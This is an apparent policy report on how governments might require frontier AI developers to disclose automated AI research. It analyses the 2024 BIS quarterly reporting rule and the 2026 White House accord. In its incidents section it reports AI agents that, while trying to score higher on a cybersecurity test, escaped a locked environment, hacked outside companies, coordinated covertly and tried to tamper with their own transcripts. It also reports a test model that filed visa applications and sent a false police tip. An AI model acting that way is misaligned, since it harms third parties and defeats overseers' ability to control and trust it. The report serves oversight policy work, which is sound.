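# Disclosure and reporting rules for automated AI research inside AI companies

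## What outsiders would need to know about automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building AI systems, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. Many sources call it "AI R&D automation". It happens mostly at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Laws usually define these companies by how much computing power they use and how much money they spend or earn. The companies do the work on their own systems, often with models they have not released, so governments and the public see little of it. Officials, lawmakers, researchers and some of the companies have proposed rules that would require developers to report on it.

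### How models help to build models

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into stages. Someone comes up with ideas and ranks them, then turns the best into experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. The experiments run, sometimes across many machines that need watching. Someone then analyses the results, which feed the next round of ideas. AI systems can already help at each stage, and in some tests they predict better than human experts which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark.

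Companies can automate AI research to different degrees. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counts any use of AI to speed up AI research as automated research, and calls it "fully automated" only when AI systems run the entire process. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says its research is not yet fully automated, and that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

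Companies usually start using a new model for automated AI research before the public hears of it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not anyone else can use it. Anthropic internally deployed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on its test of long tasks, near the limit of what the test could measure.

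The gap matters more for research than for most other uses of a model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can use an improved model for its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Improvements could therefore compound a good deal before any release.

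### What companies disclose by choice

OpenAI has twice published figures on its own research staff. In its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent here is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, and an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

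OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the sequel published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) put the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

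OpenAI's 46% figure is hard to interpret. In its September post, OpenAI said that it had until then used an AI classifier to judge which of the tasks researchers delegated had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes when estimating success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays the caveat that the mix of tasks also changed between March and October. The success rate may have risen partly because models improved and partly because researchers learned which tasks to delegate, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two effects.

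Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reported on it on 17 September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude itself produced. Comparing this 26% with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead, because OpenAI's number is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's is a share of all the work.

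Anthropic also gave METR, an outside group, access for 11 weeks between August and October. METR reviewed internal performance data and staffing and computing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an independent check on a company's own account. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions and a table describing what was missing, so readers have to take much of the rest on trust.

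Companies can also change or drop these measures at any time. Chan, Winter and colleagues found that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

### Five kinds of information

Outsiders would first want to know how capable a company's best model is, including any model it has not released. The newest voluntary disclosure covers part of this. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI published its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text, before the second stage of training in which it learns to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that companies rarely share such data. The measure is useful for forecasting how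 strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out whatever the second stage adds.

Capability at AI research is narrower than general capability, and a model's general scores are a poor guide to it. Fist and colleagues cite an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. Yet GPT-6, one of OpenAI's strongest models, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Outsiders can use such results to judge what a model could do for a research team that used it well.

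Outsiders would need to know how much a company actually uses AI in its research, including how many agents run, on which tasks, with how much of the computing power, and whether they have a part in high-stakes decisions. Two developers with equally good models might automate to very different degrees. Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can.

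Outsiders would also need to know about a company's risk management, meaning how it decides to widen a model's internal use, who reviews what the agents produce, and what would make it stop. Frontier developers set out some of this in safety frameworks, published documents on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Outsiders need to know how a company applied its framework as well as what it contains. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows why. METR's reviewers, who had seen a private version of the report, agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

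Incidents are the hardest thing for outsiders to learn about. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that about 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks afterwards. The episode would have been hard to keep quiet because it affected other companies, but an incident that stays within a developer's own network has no outside victims who could report it.

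The five are most useful together. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-written work increase. Someone who saw only one of those trends might not worry.

### Why governments want it, and why some doubt the need

One reason for disclosure is to let outsiders see early whether AI progress is speeding up. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on what Chan, Winter and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or *r*, which reflects the balance between a growing automated workforce and the increasing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Progress fades when *r* is below 1, continues at a steady pace when it is exactly 1, and accelerates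 for as long as it is above 1. Estimates from historical data on three subfields of AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

The estimates are based on little data and a simplified model, as the people who use them admit. Better estimates would need figures that only the companies have, showing how they split research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers.

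The other reason is shrinking human review. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap because agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, since agents leave extensive logs and can be monitored constantly in ways that human staff would not accept. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger at a given company.

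Sceptics of an AI-driven speed-up have a fair case. When Fist and colleagues wrote in August, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up, though a new Anthropic model beat that index's earlier trend in November. METR's assessment that month found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and METR thought AI assistance was the likely cause of most of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies, and that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work. Fist and colleagues add that even full automation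 might only sustain the present trend, because computing power is limited or because ideas get harder to find.

These doubts are a stronger argument against heavy rules than against reporting. If automation turns out to do little for overall progress, a government that collected the data will have used some of its own time and the companies' to learn that. Reporting still carries a risk beyond the paperwork, and Fist and colleagues, who favour legislated transparency, warn against setting up a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

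### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement. Senior executives were among them, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) had counted 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

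Fist and colleagues read the statement as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would carry serious risks, and that the option of slowing down is a good answer to those risks. They object, correctly, that the signatories justified none of these claims specifically and that the request could cover almost any policy. But a government cannot control the pace of research it has no way to measure, so the vague request for the ability to slow down helped advance the more modest idea of requiring companies to report on that research.

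Calls for rules quickly followed the statement. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, backed it and asked for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Two days later Fist and colleagues put transparency about automated research first among their 23 recommendations. In September Pachocki called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, and OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. The statement was probably not the only cause, since Gottheimer also cited the summer's security incidents.

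### The decisions a reporting regime must make

Even if people agree that companies should report, whoever designs the reporting rules still has to decide the following. The legal basis comes first because it limits what anyone can demand afterwards.

1. On what legal basis do developers report? Congress or a state can pass a law, an agency can use a power it already has, or the government can ask companies to agree.
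2. What goes into a filing, the report that a developer submits to a government body? Each of the five kinds of information has its own measures, and some are much easier to collect than others.
3. Which office is the receiving body, the one that takes in the filings and may question the developer about them?
4. What stays secret, from whom, and how does the receiving body protect it? Anthropic's redactions give an idea of how much a company may want to hold back.
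5. When are filings due? A periodic filing falls due on fixed dates, such as every quarter, and an event-triggered filing within a set time after something happens or comes to light. The choice affects staleness, the time between the state of affairs a report describes and the moment someone relies on it. Mythos Preview's six weeks of unannounced use would fit between two quarterly filings.
6. How does anyone know that a filing is accurate, when the company picks the tasks, runs the models and often has an AI system do the grading?
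7. What does the public eventually get to see? One answer is a public summary, a version of the filing without its sensitive details. Others are to publish the data late, or only as totals for the whole industry.

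## The US quarterly reporting rule proposed in 2024

The US government has tried once to make AI developers report under an existing law, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to prepare American industry for war. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls and industrial surveys, used the act to send AI companies a mandatory survey, then proposed to collect similar answers every quarter. BIS never made the quarterly rule final, but the government still has that power, and the proposed rule is detailed enough to work out what officials would have learned from it about automated AI research.

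### The power to demand information

The Defense Production Act lets the President move government orders to the front of a company's queue and pay companies to expand production. Section 705 also lets the President require reports from any person, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power extends to studies of "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense".

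Executive Order 13603 delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. BIS uses it to survey particular industries at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies. It usually asks about employment, supply chains, production, research and development, and investment.

Before an inquiry under the Act, someone with authority must define its scope and purpose, and there must be no adequate data already available from a federal or "other responsible agency". The second condition is easy to meet for automated AI research at present, but it would become harder if another law required developers to send the same figures to a different office.

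Anyone who wilfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is small, about the cost of four days of agent use by OpenAI's median researcher. The prison term is a more serious threat, but prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person broke the rule on purpose. The government can also issue a subpoena and, if the company ignores it, ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that defies the order is in contempt of court, and this process is probably the most likely way to get answers from a large developer.

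In return, the Act gives companies strong confidentiality protections. If a company asks for confidential treatment, or the President considers the information confidential, nobody may disclose it unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks it faces the same $10,000 fine and year in prison. The clause makes no exception for Congress. These protections give companies good reason to answer candidly, but the public would learn nothing from the filings unless the companies or the President allowed it.

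### Executive Order 14110 and the first survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. A dual-use foundation model was a large, general-purpose model that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples included help with making weapons, powerful hacking, and the evasion of human control through deception.

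BIS sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Congress has rarely passed a technology law that fast, and speed is the main argument for using an existing power. The confidentiality clause covers the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were.

### How the quarterly procedure would have worked

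The survey was a single request. To make reporting ongoing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. A foreign developer that trained its models abroad and had no American entity would not have had to report.

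The proposed rule placed requirements only on covered people and organisations above a computing threshold. For models, the threshold was a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. For hardware, it was a cluster whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at the hardware threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Real clusters run below their maximum, so in practice it would take some weeks. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

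The procedure had these steps:

1. **Notice.** By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, the company emails BIS to say which activities above the thresholds it is engaged in or plans for the next six months.
2. **Questions.** BIS replies with written questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer. The draft set no deadline for BIS to send them.
3. **Corrections.** If a notice or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it, and BIS can send it back as often as necessary.
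4. **Clarification.** If BIS wants to follow up on an answer, the company has seven days to respond, though it may ask for longer.
5. **Exit.** A company with nothing more to report must confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it can stop filing.

The six-month look-ahead would have given BIS early warning of training runs that companies planned far ahead, but it would have worked less well when they changed their plans between notices. Suppose a company decided in February to start a large training run in September. The run would appear in its April notice, and if BIS sent its questions the same day, it would have the answers by 15 May, almost four months before training began. But if the company decided in late April to start a run in June, the run would first appear in the July notice, after training had begun.

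BIS's questions would have had to cover four subjects, and could have covered others. The first was training and development activities, including how the company protected them from attack. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how the company secured them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the problems. The fourth was any other information on the models' safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

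BIS expected the reporting to take little work. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, and 1,000 hours each for five companies. BIS estimated the hours before it had settled the quarterly questions, although it could draw on the January survey.

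### The dispute over using a defence law

The public could comment on the draft until 11 October 2024. BIS particularly wanted advice on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it called "extremely sensitive". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, submitted *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024). The submission asked for broader quarterly reports that would give a more accurate picture of red-team results and safety practices. It also proposed a registry of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies could report matters vital to national defence. The channel would have added the most, since staff see many things that a company's lawyers would not put in a filing unless BIS asked.

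The main legal objection was that the government was stretching a defence-production power into safety regulation. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, observed that broad worries about "societal harms", such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the President's order, yet its testing and reporting requirements relied on a Cold War national defence law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lent this objection some support in its own announcement, which called the information vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", wording that sounds much more like product regulation than a survey of industrial capacity.

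BIS argued in the draft that the military depends on what the AI industry can do, since makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment already use AI. It said the government therefore needs to know how many companies can build the strongest models, to decide whether to stimulate more development. The government also needs test results, because a model that behaves unpredictably is dangerous in a weapon. It needs security details because an adversary might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces rely on.

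For counting developers and clusters, this defence is convincing, since that is an industry study in the plainest sense. It also works fairly well for test results, as any buyer of military equipment wants to know how it fails. And the objection overstates what the rule would have done. BIS set no safety standard in it and claimed no power to stop a training run. The weaker point in BIS's case, to my mind the more interesting one for anyone reviving the idea, is duration: 

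Congress used the term "industry studies", and a study normally ends, but the quarterly reporting duty would have lasted as long as a company kept training large models. BIS could respond that section 705 also allows the President to "require such reports" as are needed to administer the Act. No court had to decide the question, because the rule never took effect.

BIS also left out a useful argument. It quoted the parts of the Act's definition of national defence that cover military production, homeland security and space, but omitted the protection of critical infrastructure, which *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists in the same definition. That wording easily covers models that can break into power grids. Critics of the Act would see this as another example of how broadly it can be applied. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay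 for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool for presidential intervention in the economy, which both parties have used under an ever-wider idea of national defence. But Congress did much of that widening itself by amending the definition.

### How the rule ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term and 101 days after comments on the draft rule closed. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes the order as "now defunct". BIS had written the rule to carry out section 4.2 of the order, so the revocation removed the instruction it was acting on.

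When a President creates a reporting duty by executive order, the next President can revoke it just as quickly, without a vote in Congress. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to undo, since an agency normally has to go through a public process to repeal one. The government took more than ten months after the order to publish a draft rule, and ran out of time to finalize it.

### Whether the power is in force today

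The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, but most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 and let it lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the bill's text, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a trade association's summary, confirms that the version Congress passed included the extension. The President signed the bill in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

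As of 5 December 2026, the survey power is in force but is due to expire in six days. Section 705 may outlast the rest of the Act, because the President holds its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". However, the expiry clause, titled *Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code, lists the sections that survive and omits section 705. Reading that clause strictly would make the two-year extension meaningless, so courts would probably let the power continue until December 2028. Even then, BIS could demand only what it needs to administer or enforce the Act. With most of the Act expired, there would be little left to administer, so the extension would be more useful for finishing an inquiry than for starting a new one into AI companies.

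The House Financial Services Committee approved a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. It would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fines from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to report and for leaking. It would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology that would consider AI. As of mid-August, the Senate had no matching bill.

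If Congress renews the Act, BIS could survey AI companies again without a new version of Executive Order 14110. That order instructed the Commerce Department to use its survey power, but Executive Order 13603 had already delegated the power to the department. BIS had also planned to run the quarterly reports under an existing paperwork clearance for its industrial surveys, which would save time if the clearance is still current. BIS still conducts such surveys. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, would survey about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence. If the Act is renewed, another AI survey would depend mostly on whether an administration wants one.

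### What the rule would have shown about automated research

If BIS had finalized the rule and every developer had complied, officials would have known a good deal about the strongest models, including unreleased ones, because the duty to report depended on training, not release. For example, Anthropic would have reported Claude Mythos Preview if the model's training run crossed the threshold. But the notice would not have included the date Anthropic's researchers started using the model.

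Companies could also have made progress without reaching the reporting threshold. The draft counted later stages, such as reinforcement learning, as training, but did not settle whether companies had to add them to the first stage when calculating a run's size. Experiments are a bigger gap, because automated AI research consists largely of runs too small to report. A thousand runs of 10^23 operations use as much computing as one reportable run, but none of them would have triggered a notice.

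BIS would have learned little about how good the models were at research. The draft listed the dangers for which the government wanted test results: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list did not include skill at designing experiments or improving training code. A company could also have argued that a test of research skill was not red-teaming, which the draft defined as a search for flaws and vulnerabilities.

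The notices would have revealed almost nothing about how much companies used AI in their own research. Companies would have reported that they had large clusters, but not how they divided them between training, serving customers and running research agents. BIS was not obliged to ask for figures like OpenAI's success rates for its agents or Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work. Nor did it have to ask who reviewed the agents' code, or what would make a company restrict a model's internal use. A developer might have filed on time every quarter, with few changes between filings, while agents took over much of its research. Officials could have noticed this only indirectly, if the company's models started to improve faster than its reported training runs explained.

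The draft rule did not require companies to report incidents as they happened, so BIS would have received reports of them late or not at all. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment. The July notice would have been due six days earlier, and the next one on 15 October. If BIS had sent questions that day and asked about escapes, the answer would have been due on 14 November, 116 days after the public disclosure. The seven-day deadline for clarifications would have helped only if BIS already had an answer to follow up on.

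BIS could have closed many of these gaps without amending the rule. Using agents to write training code is arguably an activity "related to" developing a model, and the open-ended topic of national security risks would have covered escapes. Questions about agents might even have had a stronger legal basis than questions about red-team tests, because BIS has long asked other industries about their workforce and production capacity. The number of agents a company runs, and how much of its research they do, are facts about its workforce and its capacity to produce better models.

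## Reporting agreed with the White House in 2026

The government can also get information from AI companies through agreements, which the Trump administration preferred in 2026. Between June and December, the White House set up a voluntary framework for early access to new models, signed an accord with six companies, told the whole industry to report incidents, and announced deadlines for the six to carry out the accord. Under the known terms, officials would see some models before release and hear about accidents, but no developer has to tell the government how much of its research is done by AI systems.

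### Thirty days of early access

The framework goes back to an executive order of 2 June. Participating developers give the government 30 days of early access to a frontier model, so officials can examine it themselves. They could, for example, test how well it designs experiments or debugs training code. Under the rule BIS proposed in 2024, they would instead have read the company's account of its own tests.

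Early access is less useful for internal deployment. "Early" presumably means before release, and a model kept for a company's own researchers has no release date. Even when a release is planned, 30 days can be too short to cover the start of internal use. If the government's 30 days had ended on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, officials would have first seen the model at least 12 days after the company's staff started using it.

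Outsiders could not check how the framework dealt with such cases because the White House had not published it. On 9 September, 99 days after the order, a coalition wrote to the President asking him to release the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a "confidential process where the federal government obtains priority access" to frontier systems. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed the letter, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

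The coalition had a good point. Under its 2024 draft rule, BIS would have kept the companies' answers secret, but anyone could read the draft and see what subjects the questions would cover. Under the 2026 framework, a member of Congress could not look up which models counted or what a participating company had agreed to. Publishing the terms would reveal no trade secrets.

### One accord with two names

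President Trump signed two documents on 29 September. One is an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications. The order places no requirements on developers, and "super intelligence" in later federal papers means AI.

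The other document is the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists these signatories and describes four voluntary steps. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes a four-point plan called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the same six companies signed after the same meeting.

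These are almost certainly the same document, because the companies, the date, the main promises and Trump's description of the agreement as "morally binding" all match.

The companies promised to put in place "robust internal controls" and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. According to Duball, the controls are meant to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model (alignment is how far a model does what its developers intend). Staff who oversee the models are to have enough power to "ensure models do not hack" or gain unintended access to other systems. Each company would also set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of its internal and external auditors.

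The internal team and the auditor report to the board committee. None of the four steps is a filing, so the information stays inside the company unless it chooses to share it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That fairly describes who does the checking, but the signatories also wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

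### The October instruction on incidents

The White House went further on 9 October, after Anthropic told the government about misbehaviour by its models. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary that draws on two sources, reports that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. None reached the review stage, and the department said nobody had broken into its network. Philadelphia police had also received a made-up murder tip from an Anthropic model.

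The administration responded by instructing all AI companies to disclose the details of any safety incident involving their models to the authorities as soon as it comes to light, contain the damage, and work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees compliance. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

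AiSeek calls the instruction mandatory and reports that the administration has not specified a penalty. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. To punish a company that refused, the government would need a statute, and the obvious candidate is section 705 of the Defense Production Act. AiSeek also goes too far in saying the White House has ended its voluntary approach, since the accord's commitments were still voluntary in December.

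Even so, a company that had just broken into someone else's system would find it hard to ignore an instruction from the Director of National Intelligence. The larger weakness is that the duty starts only when someone notices the incident. Anthropic's model sent its first visa application in May and the company discovered the problem in late September, so even a one-hour disclosure deadline would not have shortened those four months.

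### The December dates

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a set of them after the six companies met the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them. By 31 December, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

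By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Only the roadmap involves telling the public anything. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no date by which the auditor must finish. Whether audits can show that a company's reports are accurate depends on what the auditors may see, and the companies have not published those terms.

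### Whether any of this covers automated AI research

The White House arrangements incidentally relate to some of the five kinds of information that outsiders would want about automated AI research. Early access could show officials what a model can do, including how well it does research if they test for that. Under the October instruction, they should also learn of escapes and break-ins, many of which will involve models under development. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face, and a test model sent Anthropic's visa applications.

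The accord covers the companies' risk management, but the government would learn about it only if a company or its auditor passed the findings on. The accord does not cover how much a company uses AI in its research. Nobody has asked the companies how many agents they run, how much computing power those agents use, or which decisions people have handed over to them.

The minimum standards due in January could still cover automated research. If a company's standards required a person to review any agent-written change to its training code, an auditor would have to find out how many such changes there were and how many a person had actually read, which is close to measuring the oversight gap. But each company writes its own standards, and if one left out its research agents, its auditor would have nothing to check about them. The roadmaps due on 31 December will give an early sign of whether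 companies plan to include them.

### The case for agreement

An agreement is quicker to reach than legislation. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the September meeting, said afterwards that the technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". Trump opposes federal legislation, and Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). With both Congress and the President against a new law, the accord may have been the most that Washington could get this autumn.

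The advantage is smaller compared with the power the government already had. BIS sent AI companies its first mandatory survey 88 days after President Biden's order. The accord's signatories had 93 days, from 29 September to 31 December, to hire an auditor, and the government will receive no data when they do.

A better argument for reporting by agreement is that a cooperating company can let outsiders use its models, talk to its staff and ask follow-up questions. METR reviewed Anthropic by agreement and learned things that a written questionnaire would not have brought out. Trump made a related point about expertise when he told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The government has legal powers to inspect premises and take testimony, but officials with a subpoena would still need engineers to explain what they were looking at.

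An agreement can also be a trial run for a law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". If auditors and companies work out over the next year which controls they can check, Congress would have tested rules to write into a statute. The Cato Institute, a critic of the Defense Production Act, responded fairly warmly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) writes for Cato that the document charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation and is "in many ways a positive step", but leaves other questions in frontier AI governance unanswered. So people who would fight a reporting mandate may accept a voluntary standard, which makes the standard easier to keep.

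### The case against

A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when naming the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public. If a company announced a safety control and never put it in place, a deception case would be one of the few ways to enforce the promise. Such cases would be a poor way to get regular reports, since the commission would first need some reason to suspect that the promise was false.

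Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers were the "only way" to reduce the harms of AI. That is too strong, given what METR learned through its agreement with Anthropic. But METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed, and any company can end such an agreement when it becomes uncomfortable.

On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security for months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed executives calling for faster model testing, and according to Duball's summary of the report, the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. An internal safety team would face the same pressure to move quickly. The accord's external auditor and board committee are meant to counter this, and they could work if the auditor can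 talk to staff without managers present and the committee is willing to delay a launch.

The June order is as easy to revoke as Biden's was, and any signatory could leave the accord. The next administration would inherit no right to the data and might not inherit the data itself. Even the accord's moral obligations apply only to its signatories, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

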